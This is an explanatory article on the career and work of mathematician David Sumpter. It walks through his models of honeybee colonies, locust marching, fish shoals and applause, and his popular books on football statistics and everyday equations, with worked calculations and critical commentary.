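# David Sumpter: career, research and books

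## From a doctorate on honeybees to a chair in Uppsala

David Sumpter is a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden. He studies collective behaviour, the group patterns, such as a moving shoal or a shared choice of food, that arise when individuals respond to one another. His main work for specialists is the book *Collective Animal Behavior* (2010). Since 2016 he has also written for the general public about football, equations for daily life, and algorithms, which are fixed procedures, usually computer programs, that turn data into decisions, rankings or predictions.

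Sumpter moved from studying animals to studying people, and then algorithms. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *From grasshoppers to human group behavior*, his earlier work on grasshoppers and fish was useful for studying segregation in the housing market, because people also move in patterns that the same kind of model can describe. Many algorithms in public life also rely on models of people, and someone who builds such models is well placed to ask what they assume and whether their predictions are accurate. According to Uppsala University's 2020 profile, *David Sumpter creates structure in apparent randomness*, only Stephen Hawking had drawn a larger audience than Sumpter for a lecture at Oxford Mathematics. More recently, Sumpter has taught free video courses on AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, with lessons including *1.4 Visualisation*.

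### Education and posts

Born in London, Sumpter grew up in Scotland and took his doctorate in Manchester. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry on his supervisor, David S. Broomhead, dates the degree to 2000 and places it at the Victoria University of Manchester. Broomhead had studied chemistry and written a thesis in quantum mechanics before he specialised in dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time.

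Sumpter then moved to Oxford's Department of Zoology on a Royal Society research fellowship. *Project Profiles*, from CABDyN, an Oxford network for research on complex systems, describes two lines of work from those years. One treated ants as interacting particles that follow simple rules of thumb. The other asked how interactions between individual animals make a population grow or shrink. The introduction to *David Sumpter four way interview* (2016) also mentions a research post in Cambridge but gives no date or department.

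The year of Sumpter's appointment at Uppsala is harder to establish. His entry in the university's staff catalogue, *David J.T. Sumpter*, gives no starting date. The earliest dated paper it lists, on the evolution of helping and harming, is from 2007, which suggests that he arrived around then. But a list of papers is weak evidence for the date of a professorship, so 2007 is only an estimate.

In April 2011 Sumpter was publishing from Uppsala's Mathematics Department. In 2020, Uppsala University Magazine's *The Ten Equations you need to know…* gave his address as the Department of Information Technology. Uppsala University's *Entertaining mathematician gets prize* (2022), which announced that he had won the Disa Prize for his popular science books, also described him as formerly in mathematics and now in information technology. The staff catalogue lists him as a professor in both, in systems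 engineering within information technology and in statistics, AI and data science within mathematics. For a time he also held a post at the Institute for Futures Studies while working at Uppsala.

### Travelling from A to B

Sumpter's fullest account of how he works is *How to Model Honeybee Colonies* (2015), an article he wrote for an issue of the magazine of the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) dedicated to Broomhead. He compares mathematics to a journey from A to B in which every step is logical. The starting point, A, is a list of exact rules, and B is whatever those rules predict. Modelling adds the messier job of matching A and B to some part of the real world, by choosing assumptions that describe it and then comparing the predictions with data.

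In this view, no single branch of mathematics is the applied one. Sumpter thinks a modeller should choose equations the way he chooses transport, by what gets there fastest and most reliably. He cycles to work but takes the train between Manchester and London.

The first journey in the article ends at Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why worker bees raise the queen's offspring instead of having their own. Under this rule, a worker should help when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the worker and queen are related, *b* is the benefit to the queen and *c* is the loss to the worker.

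To derive the rule, Sumpter starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can either help the other or do nothing. Helping takes *c* from the helper and gives *b* to the partner. Between strangers, doing nothing is always better, since it saves *c* whatever the partner does. If the players are relatives, each also counts a share *r* of any benefit the other receives. When the partner helps, helping back is worth (1 + *r*)*b* − *c*, and doing nothing is worth *b*. When the partner does nothing, helping is worth *rb* − *c*, and doing nothing is worth 0. In both cases, helping is better exactly when *rb* > *c*.

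The logic is fine, but A is questionable, because a hive contains tens of thousands of bees and there is no particular reason to think that any two of them are playing a prisoner's dilemma. A different game changes the condition for helping, and Sumpter states that only the prisoner's dilemma gives the rule in precisely this form. He describes the resulting quarrel among theorists as heated. Some consider the rule largely meaningless, while others rearrange each new problem until a version of the rule appears. Many biologists still use it because it works.

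### From one insect to the colony

Sumpter's early papers with Broomhead took up a related question, whether one can work out what a colony will do from what each insect does. Their *Formalising the Link between Worker and Society in Honey Bee Colonies* (1998) appeared in the proceedings of a Paris workshop on agent-based simulation, two years before Sumpter's doctorate. An agent-based model gives each individual its own rules and simulates the group behaviour that follows from them.

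A later example from the IMA article shows both the appeal and the weakness of such models. In spring a queen leaves the hive with around 10,000 workers to find a new home. Only a few hundred scouts, 2% or 3% of the swarm, have visited the chosen site, yet the whole swarm gets there. Madeleine Beekman and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where scouts streak through the crowd and the other bees follow whoever is moving fast. Iain Couzin and colleagues then showed, with a more general model, that a small minority can steer a large group even when the followers cannot tell who is leading. The two sets of rules produced much the same swarm, so simulation alone could not show which was right. Experimenters had to film real swarms from below. They found a small number of fast bees near the top, but when Sumpter wrote in 2015 nobody had conclusively shown that these were the scouts.

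Agent-based simulations are also hard for other researchers to reproduce, which makes it hard to build on the results. In a 2001 paper with Broomhead and G. B. Blanchard on ant colonies, Sumpter addressed this problem with process algebra, a formal notation from computer science for systems whose parts act at the same time and affect one another. The modeller writes down the states an ant can be in (such as resting or working), the actions it can take in each state, and how one ant's action can change another's state. The colony's behaviour then follows by fixed rules of calculation. Two researchers who start from the same description have the same model, because no part of it is hidden in the details of a program.

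This worked well until the models needed space and continuous variables, which Sumpter writes made them cumbersome. An ant's position can take any value across the floor of a nest, and what it does next may depend on exactly which other ants are close by. A notation built around separate states, such as resting and working, has to divide all of this into pieces and track each one. Bees raise the same difficulty. In 2000 Sumpter and Broomhead had published a paper on the shape of honeybee clusters that regulate their own temperature, which can hardly be modelled without position and heat. Another joint paper, in 2001, dealt with the step from individual behaviour to population dynamics. In 2015 Sumpter still regarded finding a dependable general framework for detailed models of large systems as a largely unsolved problem.

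### Dancing bees as balls in an urn

Some questions about a colony can be answered with a much simpler model. A honeybee that has found food performs a waggle dance, which tells other bees where the food is. Often some bees dance for one site while others dance for another, and they compete for the same followers. Sumpter models this competition as a Pólya urn, in which black balls stand for bees dancing for site 1 and white balls for bees dancing for site 2. A follower picks a dancer at random, goes to the site she is advertising, and comes back to dance for it. In the model, a ball is drawn at random and returned to the urn with another of the same colour. This is positive feedback, in which the more individuals do something, the more likely others are to do it.

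The urn starts with one black and one white ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing four blacks is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or 1/5. The sequence black, black, white, white has a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/5, or 1/30, and there are six possible orders, so an even split also has a chance of 1/5. Three blacks and one white can come up in four orders, each with a chance of 1/20, which again gives 1/5, and the same is true of three whites and one black. After four draws the urn holds six balls, and every split from 1:5 to 5:1 is equally likely. If the four followers had ignored the dancers and tossed coins, an even split would have been six times as likely as four blacks.

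Early luck also has a lasting effect. The long-run share of black balls follows a beta distribution, and for an urn that starts at 1:1, every share between none and all is equally likely. If an urn has reached five black balls and one white, its long-run black share will average 5/6, and the chance that white ends up with the long-run majority is 1 in 32.

This is hard to reconcile with the IMA article's remark that the urn allows bees to avoid getting locked into an unprofitable food source. The plain urn cannot support that remark, if only because its two sites are equally good. But Sumpter is thinking of a case where one site is better, so it produces more intense dancing and adds balls faster. Suppose each white draw adds two white balls, while each black draw still adds one black ball.

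The start of the process changes less than one might expect. The chance that white wins all four of the first draws rises from 20% to about 27%. The chance that black wins all four stays at exactly 20%, because white's advantage has no effect until somebody draws a white ball. One colony in five therefore still sends its first four followers to the worse site.

The long-run outcome changes, with almost the whole urn ending up white. Starting from five black balls and one white, black has a 5/6 chance of gaining one ball, so it grows on average by 5/6 of a ball per draw, or a sixth of its present number. White has a 1/6 chance of gaining two balls, so it grows on average by a third of its present number. White therefore grows twice as fast in proportion, however far behind it starts. If growth follows these averages, there will be 25 balls of each colour after 32 more draws.

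Sumpter is right that the colony escapes, but it may not escape quickly. With 500 black balls and 100 white, the same calculation gives 3,200 draws before the colours are level, because balls never leave the urn and old dances count as much as new ones. Real bees stop dancing, and a model of a colony that responds rapidly to change, as Sumpter says honeybees do, needs some similar way to reduce the influence of old dances.

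The escape also depends on followers responding in simple proportion to the number of dancers. Suppose instead that the pull of each site is proportional to the square of its numbers. With five black balls to one white, the chance of drawing black is now 25/26, and black's proportional growth is two and a half times white's, even though white still adds two balls at a time. The early leader will usually win, and the colony is stuck with it. According to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, groups depend on non-linear responses, in which the pull is out of proportion to the numbers, when they have to settle on a single option. These responses let a group make a clear choice, but they also create the risk of getting stuck with a bad one.

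Ants recruit one another to food with chemical trails, a form of positive feedback, and in earlier laboratory experiments colonies often failed to switch when a more rewarding food source became available. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) found that crowding at feeding sites limited this feedback in colonies of *Lasius niger* and in an agent-based model, so the ants stayed flexible even with strong recruitment. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), from Sumpter's own group, showed that the feedback strength that gives a group its highest chance of picking the best option depends on how many options there are. If an option is added, a group tuned for the old number can change its preference in a way that looks irrational.

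### Stupid questions

Sumpter thinks the urn, despite all it leaves out, and small sets of differential equations still give more insight into how honeybees collect food than detailed simulations do. He also thinks the urn is a trap, because it is pleasant to analyse and a mathematician can spend years on ever more obscure variations of it without learning anything about bees. He admits to doing this now and then.

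Sumpter's solution is to ask what would "surprise and excite Tom Seeley", the biologist whose experiments, collected in *The Wisdom of the Hive* (1995), showed how a colony divides its work. If such a biologist would learn nothing from a model, or could not follow the explanation of it, Sumpter considers it a failure of applied mathematics, however good the theorems. The idea of streaking scouts meets this demanding standard because it led people to go out and film the bees.

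Sumpter owes much of this attitude to Broomhead, with whom he used to discuss these problems in Manchester pubs. Broomhead had more patience for mathematical diversions, but both held that an applied mathematician has a duty to keep talking to biologists and to let their problems drive the mathematics. Broomhead's most useful advice to him was "You should never be afraid to ask a stupid question." He reasoned that applied mathematicians always have an excuse, because they can tell a biologist that they are mathematicians and tell a pure mathematician that they are mathematical biologists.

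Broomhead did this after seminars. He would apologise for being a bit thick and ask about one of the speaker's assumptions, and five minutes later the speaker would admit to some confusion about it too. His questions were about A, where Hamilton's rule runs into difficulty and a clever derivation doesn't help. Sumpter acknowledges that the method is risky. Looking back on formal models of the hive, film animation turned into biology and doubts about Hamilton's rule, he wrote that he still did not know which were genius and which were idiocy.

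## How simple rules explain animal groups

In *Collective Animal Behavior*, the 2010 Princeton book that gathers this research, Sumpter asks how the behaviour of individual animals produces patterns in a group, and why natural selection would favour that behaviour. He combines work by behavioural ecologists on what an animal gains from living in a group with ideas from physics and mathematics about how order can arise without a leader.

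The book is organised by what groups do rather than by species. Separate chapters cover how animals come together, pass on information, make decisions, move together, synchronise, build structures and regulate themselves. Two further chapters cover more complicated interactions and the evolution of co-operation. Sumpter also compares animals with people, and one of his case studies is racial segregation.

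Leah Edelstein-Keshet (2011), a mathematician who reviewed the book for *Physics Today*, enjoyed it and shared it with undergraduates. But she found the chapter on moving together "more anecdotal than authoritative", because Sumpter had left out much work on how groups organise themselves, some of it from as early as 1951. She also pointed out that quite different rules can all produce lifelike groups. This problem had arisen with the rival simulations of honeybee swarms, and Sumpter has met it repeatedly in his own experiments.

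### Marching locusts

Young locusts have no wings and migrate on foot, often devastating crops in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. Sumpter, then at Oxford, said in the news article *Synchronising the Swarm* (2006) that controlling the swarms depends on understanding how they form.

His team borrowed a model from theoretical physics in which each particle moves at a fixed speed and keeps turning towards the average direction of its neighbours, with a small random error. When there are few particles, they seldom meet, and the errors keep their directions mixed. When there are more, alignment spreads faster than the errors can disrupt it, and at a critical density almost all of them start moving the same way.

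To test this, the team put different numbers of desert locust nymphs in a ring-shaped arena, filmed them and tracked them automatically. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective behavior in locust swarms*, sparse locusts bumped into one another with no common direction, much like particles in a gas, while more crowded ones moved together like a fluid. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2006, with Jerome Buhl as first author and Sumpter as second, followed by Iain Couzin, J. Hale, E. Despland, E. Miller and S. J. Simpson.

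Marching groups of locust nymphs sometimes reversed direction without an external cause. These reversals stopped above about 75 nymphs per square metre, as Hopkin (2006) reported in *When locusts swarm en masse*, so the path of a very dense swarm may be easier to predict. Marching starts at lower densities. *Anisotropic interaction and motion states of locusts in a hopper band*, a later study of a marching band of nymphs, gives 20 per square metre as the usual figure.

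The physics model correctly predicted the sudden change, but this did not show that locusts follow its rule. Sumpter told Hopkin that nobody knew exactly how they coordinate. He speculated that cannibalism might be involved, since a locust that walks in the same direction as the others is less likely to bump into one and get eaten. In *Individual Pause-and-Go Motion Is Instrumental to the Formation and Maintenance of Swarms* (2014), Ariel, Ophir and colleagues proposed a different rule. They saw that their locusts kept stopping, and treated each stop as a point where the insect reassesses its situation and decides what to do next.

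More recent evidence shows that marching desert locusts do not explicitly align with their neighbours, which counts against the borrowed rule. Instead, a model explains the marching by having each locust represent the bearings to its neighbours internally and then settle on one direction. The 2006 team was still right about the transition, although the model that predicted it relied on explicit alignment.

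### Copying above a threshold

Other groups have to choose between separate options, such as two nests or two escape routes. Here Sumpter's main idea is the quorum response, a rule by which an individual becomes sharply more likely to copy a choice once a threshold number of others have made it. A common way to write the chance of copying is

*x*^*k* / (*T*^*k* + *x*^*k*)

where *x* is the number who have already chosen the option, *T* is the threshold and *k* is the steepness. When *x* equals *T*, the chance is one half whatever the steepness. With a threshold of 5, a gentle rule and a steep one compare as follows.

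| Number who have already chosen | Chance of copying, *k* = 1 | Chance of copying, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

Suppose one animal in a group of ten goes the wrong way. Under the gentle rule, each of the other nine has a 1 in 6 chance of copying it, so on average 1.5 follow. Under the steep rule, each has a 1 in 626 chance, so almost always none follow.

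If eight animals have gone the wrong way, however, the steep rule makes the next one more likely to follow them, with a chance of 0.87 rather than 0.62. The animal cannot tell whether the eight chose independently or a few made a mistake and the rest copied them.

In *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, Sumpter and Pratt list three possible benefits of agreeing on one option: the group stays together, it may choose more accurately than a lone animal would, and it may choose faster. Staying together needs only enough positive feedback, but accuracy depends on how errors spread.

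### Sticklebacks and a model predator

In *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals* (2008), Ashley Ward, Sumpter and colleagues looked for this rule in three-spined sticklebacks from a river in Leicestershire. They released one, two, four or eight fish at the foot of a Y-shaped maze with an identical refuge at the end of each arm. At the same moment, a motor began to tow painted resin replicas of sticklebacks towards one refuge or both. They ran 20 trials for each combination of group size and replicas. Ward and Jens Krause designed the study, Ward and Sumpter performed the research, and all three wrote the paper. Couzin and Paul Hart helped to analyse the data.

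A single replica fish was enough to lead a lone fish or a pair. Groups of four and eight showed no significant tendency to follow one replica, but they did follow two. When equal numbers of replicas went each way, the real fish still tended to end up together on one side, so they were also responding to one another.

The team then put a 20-centimetre resin perch, a model of a local predator, in one arm. Without replicas, only one in 20 lone fish swam past it. A single replica swimming past the perch drew lone fish after it, but groups of four and eight mostly went the other way. When two or more replicas swam past the perch, pairs of fish did the same about 80% of the time, and groups of four or eight did so 30–40% of the time.

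The fitted model explains why group size matters. It replaces the fixed threshold *T* with the numbers of fish that are still undecided and that have gone the other way, so a leader has less influence in a large undecided group. Without a predator, the best-fitting steepness was about 3.2. At that value, a lone fish facing one replica has a chance of about 0.23 of following it in each time step and 0.008 of going the other way. For a fish in an undecided group of eight, one replica barely raises the chance of going in the replica's direction, from 0.0078 to 0.0084. Two replicas raise it to 0.013, and every fish that follows them makes the rest more likely to follow.

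Ward and colleagues explain the protection against errors by multiplying probabilities. If one fish has a 5% chance of error, two particular fish will make independent errors together only 0.25% of the time. This calculation overstates the protection, because a group of eight contains 28 pairs. If all eight choose independently, at least one goes wrong in 34% of trials and at least two do in 6%. Requiring two leaders instead of one still cuts the chance of a false lead to about a sixth.

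The researchers used simulations to test whether copying makes fish more accurate. Each simulated fish had a one in three chance of error when alone. Groups of two and four did hardly better than that, because the first fish to move has nobody to copy. Groups of eight and sixteen made fewer errors, but only with a steep response. At *k* = 1, copying brought no improvement. The experiments directly support the steep response, but the evidence that it makes fish more accurate comes mainly from these simulations.

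Later work supports part of this account. Ward, Krause and Sumpter (*Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, 2012) found that sticklebacks also followed others to a food patch, and later away from it, once the number of fish initiating the move passed a threshold. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, 2019) gave a theoretical reason why a threshold can work better than a simple majority. Animals can flee from nothing or fail to flee from a predator, and because one error may be much more harmful than the other, the best threshold may be well above or below half the group. However, the theory assumes independent judgements, and the sticklebacks were watching one another.

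Other results suggest that the steep response may not be universal. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes earlier data that fit a proportional rule, where each fish sometimes heads towards a randomly chosen neighbour and otherwise goes either way at random. Under this rule, a fish choosing between two neighbours on one side and one on the other would join the pair at most two-thirds of the time. With a steepness of 3.2, two leaders would have about nine times the pull of one. According to *Motion cues tune social influence in shoaling fish*, the leader's movement also matters, so counting leaders may leave out something important. Fish in that study responded strongly to objects moving much faster than the background, whatever the size of the shoal.

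Ward and colleagues concluded that groups may transfer information effectively and accurately "only through nonlinear responses". Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) question the "only" in *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality*. In their analysis, groups formed a robust consensus even when individuals used simple linear reasoning and considered at most one other individual at a time, as long as they could stay neutral. This weakens the case that agreement needs a steep response, but it weakens the claim about accuracy less, because a group can easily agree on the wrong answer.

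### From pattern back to rule

The Y-maze has the same problem as the locust arena, because a quorum model can match how many fish go left or right without identifying what each fish responds to. *A model comparison reveals dynamic social information drives the movements of humbug damselfish* makes this point about the Y-maze experiments, since many ways of following others can produce what looks like a quorum response.

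One solution is to track each animal and fit the rules to its movements from moment to moment. Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues (2011) did this with mosquitofish, a small freshwater species, in *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish*. They filmed groups of two, four and eight fish in a square tank, with 12 five-minute trials for each group size. Filming at 15 frames a second gave 4,500 positions for each fish in each video. James Herbert-Read designed the experiments with Ward and carried them out. Sumpter analysed the data with Andrea Perna, Richard Mann and Timothy Schaerf, helped to write the paper and held the European grant that supported the work.

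The simplest analysis would compare a fish's turns with its neighbours' movements, but a match doesn't prove that the fish is watching that neighbour. If one fish follows a second and the second follows a third, the first and third will move alike even if the first pays no attention to the third. So although a fish's turns in these data matched the movements of its three nearest neighbours, it may not watch all three.

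To separate these influences, the team described each turn or change of speed as the sum of effects from the fish's own last five movements, the nearest wall and each of its three nearest neighbours. They estimated the wall and neighbour effects with neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that are tuned until the outputs fit a set of examples. This let them find the shape of each response without choosing it in advance.

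Fish responded far more strongly to their nearest neighbour than to the others. A nearest neighbour 15 centimetres in front produced five times as much acceleration as a second-nearest neighbour at the same distance. Fish sped up towards a neighbour ahead and slowed down for one behind. Within about 6 centimetres, or two body lengths, they did the opposite, slowing down when the neighbour was ahead and speeding up when it was behind.

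Many earlier models kept speed constant and produced aligned groups by making animals steer to match their neighbours' direction. Herbert-Read and colleagues found only weak evidence of such matching, even though the fish they studied were well aligned. The fish could align without a matching rule by following one another, since a fish's direction best matched the direction of the fish in front about one second earlier.

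This is much better evidence than a simulation that looks right, but the finding about the nearest neighbour needs some caution. The team first fitted the effects of the nearest neighbour, the wall and the fish's own past movements, then fitted the second and third neighbours to what remained unexplained. When the positions of several neighbours could explain the same movement, this order favours the nearest. The researchers chose it because they assumed that a fish responding to its second neighbour must also respond to its first. Removing a random tenth of the data hardly changed the result, but this does not test that assumption.

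Some rules may also be impossible to recover from a particular kind of movement. Mann (2011) tested Bayesian methods for identifying interaction rules on simulated animals whose rules he already knew. When the animals were circling in a ring, he could reliably estimate their attraction and alignment, but not the distance over which they interacted. More footage of the same circling would not necessarily help, so researchers may need to film the group moving in a different way.

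A parallel study of golden shiners by Couzin, Katz and colleagues (2011), *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish*, gave independent support for much of the mosquitofish result. *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking and schooling* compares the two studies and reports that both species relied on changes of speed and showed only weak alignment. Pigeons, by contrast, aligned strongly, kept a fairly constant speed and avoided collisions mainly by turning. The 2011 rules therefore cannot serve as general rules for animal groups, and Herbert-Read and colleagues had themselves called for comparisons between species.

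The details vary even among fish. *Body size affects the strength of social interactions…* reports that larger individuals show stronger attraction and that interactions change with group size. The mosquitofish study had left open whether fish change their rules when they are in danger. Herbert-Read, Rosén and colleagues, with Sumpter as last author, studied the effect of predation in guppies in *How predation shapes the social interaction rules of shoaling fish* (2017). How a fish combines information from several neighbours was still an open problem when *Computational and robotic modeling reveal parsimonious combinations of interactions between individuals in schooling fish* appeared in 2020.

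### How an audience stops clapping

A rule that fits each individual's behaviour may still fail to reproduce the group's. *Multi-scale Inference of Interaction Rules in Animal Groups Using Bayesian Model Selection* (Mann, Perna, Strombom et al., 2013), which Sumpter co-wrote with six others, compared models with the movements of glass prawns at both the individual and group levels. In the same year, Sumpter and three colleagues applied this two-level test to people.

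For *The dynamics of audience applause* (2013), Mann, Jolyon Faria, Sumpter and Krause filmed 107 students at the University of Leeds in six groups of 13 to 20. Each group heard two seven-minute talks. The researchers told the students to applaud because the speakers were volunteers, and asked them to take notes on the speaker's body language so that they would not suspect the experiment was about clapping.

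The team compared several rules for starting to clap. People might start independently, respond to the share of the room already clapping, wait until clapping reached roughly some threshold, copy those beside them or react to the first clap. In the best model, the rate at which people started depended only on the share of the room already clapping, and rose linearly with it. With one person clapping in an audience of 20, each of the others starts at a rate of about 0.11 per second, so the second clapper joins after about half a second on average. Sitting next to someone who was clapping made no difference, probably because people could hear the whole room.

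The linear rule for clapping differs from the sticklebacks' steep one, and the group-level test supported it. When the researchers simulated a response that grew with the square of the number clapping, applause spread too fast and the whole audience clapped together for a while. In the real audiences, some people had usually stopped before the last ones started, and the linear model reproduced this.

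People were also more likely to stop clapping when others had stopped. After each clap, a person's chance of stopping was roughly 0.63 times the share of the audience who had already stopped, plus a small amount that grew with the number of claps they had made. That amount reached only 0.05 at the highest number of claps anyone made. So each person had at most about a 5% chance of stopping after a clap while everyone was still clapping, and an over 30% chance once half had stopped.

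Chance therefore strongly affects how long the applause lasts. In 10,000 simulations with identical settings, most audiences averaged 9 to 15 claps per person, but a few averaged more than 30. The averages for all 12 real talks fell within the central 95% of the simulated range. A speaker may get unusually long applause just because nobody in the audience wanted to stop first.

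## Football, equations and ways of thinking: the popular books

Sumpter came to popular writing through his hobby, football. He watched it, played it and coached an under-nines team in Uppsala, and in 2016 he said he had been thrilled at the chance to combine it with his research. Methods he had already used to study ants and fish could also describe passes, formations and crowds.

He had also shown that he could write for readers outside his specialism. His 2015 article on honeybees won the Catherine Richards Prize for the year's best article in *Mathematics Today*, the IMA's magazine. According to the IMA's *Catherine Richards Prize*, three judges score articles from 1 to 5 for quality of writing, depth of mathematics and general interest, and an article that scores below 2 on any of these cannot win.

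Another influence was Sumpter's "Fun Fridays", when his research group worked only on questions that interested them. One week they might look at polarisation in Ukrainian politics, and the next simulate shoals of fish. In Uppsala University's 2020 profile, he credited these Fridays with leading him towards popular science. They probably influenced his later books more than his football book, since he said they had been running for four years, which means they began around 2016, when the football book came out.

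The profile also raised the objection that funding his football work received from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research could have paid for research of more benefit to society. Sumpter called this criticism completely relevant and not easy to answer. He had faced similar criticism before, when people asked why anyone should pay researchers to study applause. He had concluded that the best research balances scientific urgency with problems that engage society.

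This standard is reasonable, but stating it doesn't show that football meets it. A better defence is that the methods carry over. The applause study used the same two-level test as the work on glass prawns, and Sumpter has said that football fed back into his more serious research.

### Goals at random

*Soccermatics* (2016) begins with the number of goals in a match. Sumpter assumes that a goal is equally likely at any moment, whatever the score. He explains the model step by step in *Unavoidable randomness*, a lesson in his free online course, also called Soccermatics.

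Suppose that matches average 2.7 goals and last 95 minutes. If at most one goal can come in each minute, the chance of one is 2.7/95. A match ends goalless if all 95 minutes pass without a goal, which has a chance of (1 − 2.7/95)^95, or about 6.5%. Minutes are an arbitrary unit, so the next step is to divide the match into ever shorter slots. The chance of no goals then approaches *e*^−2.7, or about 6.7%, where *e* is roughly 2.718. The chance of exactly *k* goals approaches

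2.7^*k* × *e*^−2.7 / *k*!

where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson distribution, and the only number it needs is the average.

The 380 matches of the 2012/13 Premier League season averaged 2.79 goals. The model fits the overall distribution of results well, but it predicts about 23 goalless draws, and there were 35. It also predicts a ten-goal match only once in five or six seasons, but that season had two. One was Alex Ferguson's last match as manager of Manchester United, a 5–5 draw with West Bromwich Albion.

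Sumpter's explanation is that teams at 0–0 appear to settle for a draw, while some matches "go a bit crazy". A simpler possibility is that some pairs of teams produce more goals than others. If half the matches averaged 2.1 goals and the other half 3.48, the overall average would still be 2.79 and the goals in each match would still be random. But the expected number of goalless draws would rise from 23 to 29, and ten-goal matches would be more than twice as common.

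So the two errors do not prove that players change their behaviour during a match. They also give some support to an objection in Manhattan Book Review's review of *Soccermatics* (2016), that the book fits a Poisson distribution without discussing alternatives. The course does later give each team its own scoring rate. *Simulating results*, for example, gives Manchester City an expected 2.48 goals against Arsenal, and Arsenal 0.68.

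Sumpter uses the same model to explain why some researchers describe cancer as partly bad luck. Each cell division carries a tiny chance of a harmful mutation, just as each minute of play carries a chance of a goal, so the risk grows with the number of divisions.

### From three points to the bookmakers

Narinder Singh Basra, reviewing *Soccermatics* for the IMA, writes that the book moves from events on the pitch to team management and then to the supporters. Sumpter draws formations as minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of lines that connect all the players, and discusses slime mould networks before turning to Pep Guardiola's Barcelona. His passing network for England borrows a method that researchers had used to map romantic relationships in an American high school.

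One chapter uses expected values to examine the change in 1981 from two points for a win to three. Suppose the score is level near the end of a match, and a team can either hold on for one point or attack. If it attacks, it scores the winning goal with probability *p* and concedes one with probability *q*. When a win was worth two points, scoring gained one point and conceding lost one, so attacking was the better choice only if *p* was greater than *q*. With three points for a win, scoring gains two, so attacking is better whenever 2*p* is greater than *q*.

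This makes the extra goalless draws of 2012/13 more puzzling. If both teams were settling for a point, each must have thought that attacking was more than twice as likely to lose the match as to win it, or feared defeat more than the points justified.

The last chapters of *Soccermatics* (2016) are about betting. Sumpter devised strategies for beating the bookmakers and tested them with at least part of his advance for the book. Brian Clegg, in his review, found this section very engaging. Clegg says Sumpter warns that gambling can be dangerous and that bookmakers win overall, but shows that bettors with the right mathematics may beat them by a few percentage points.

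Clegg had no interest in football but enjoyed the book because it was far more about mathematics. He gave it four stars rather than five because of the "sickeningly enthusiastic" introduction and too much detail about players and managers. Basra, who wrote for mathematicians who follow football, recommended it very highly.

### Work with clubs

After finishing the book, Sumpter began publishing analyses of matches on Twitter. In February 2016 he spoke at the OptaPro forum, a meeting of football analysts, about a method from the book for drawing tactical maps. No club had hired him then, and he joked that he might accept a three-year contract from a Premier League side.

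His best-documented later role is at Hammarby, a Stockholm club. In 2020 he and a former master's student were working there part-time on game strategy, according to Uppsala University. Hammarby finished third in the Swedish league in his first season, but that result does not show how much the analysis helped.

His links with larger clubs are less clear. The university also reported a collaboration with FC Barcelona, and Sumpter has described flying there to talk to data scientists at its youth academy. He has said only that he had meetings with most of the big Premier League clubs. Penguin's *David Sumpter*, his publisher's biography, describes these contacts as work with "a number of the world's biggest football clubs", without specifying what he did for any of them. The evidence for his role in the company Twelve is also thin. IMDb's *David Sumpter*, a short promotional biography, states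 that he runs Twelve and describes it as a football statistics tool and app.

### Ten equations

After *Outnumbered* (2018), a book on algorithms, Sumpter widened his subject again in *The Ten Equations that Rule the World* (2020). He argues that a small set of equations lies behind much of finance, social media and gambling, and that ordinary people can use the same equations to make better decisions. By his account, Google used the influencer equation to measure importance in a network, Facebook uses the advertising equation to target adverts, and YouTube used the learning equation to find out which videos people like.

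Sumpter worked through two of the ten in an online Oxford lecture in October 2020. The judgement equation is his name for Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of an explanation when new evidence arrives. If *M* is the explanation and *D* the evidence, then

P(*M* given *D*) = P(*D* given *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*D*)

where P(*D*) is the overall chance of the evidence, whether or not *M* is true.

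Sumpter uses the example of a passenger who has flown 100 times and whose plane is now shaking more than any of the earlier ones did. He puts the chance of a crash on any flight at about 1 in 10 million. He assumes that a plane about to crash would certainly shake this much, and that about 1 in 100 safe flights would too. Ten million flights would then include about 100,000 with this much shaking, and only one of them would crash. The passenger's risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000.

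The least reliable number is the 1 in 100, because it is based on a single bad flight. If only 1 safe flight in 1,000 shakes so badly, the risk rises tenfold to 1 in 10,000, which is still small enough to give the passenger good reason to calm down.

Sumpter then applies the rule to a friend who has said something nasty. He supposes that 5% of people are idiots, that idiots behave badly half the time, and that nice people do so 10% of the time. The chance of meeting an idiot who is behaving badly is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and the chance of meeting a nice person who is behaving badly is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. The probability that the friend is an idiot is therefore 2.5/(2.5 + 9.5), or about 21%, and Sumpter concludes that people should be more forgiving.

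Sumpter's numbers also give a reason to stop forgiving someone who keeps offending. If the offences are independent, a second raises the probability that the person isn't nice to 57%, and a third raises it to 87%. But the offences may not be independent, since a nice person having a bad month could easily offend three times. Sumpter admits that the figures are subjective and cares more about the habit of considering another explanation.

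The reward equation keeps a running score *Q* for an activity:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × latest reward

where *α* sets how much the latest experience counts. For a television series, Sumpter sets *α* to one half, rounds *Q* up to a whole number and stops watching when it falls to seven or below. A series that scores nine for its first episode and six for its second averages 7.5, which rounds up to eight, so he keeps watching.

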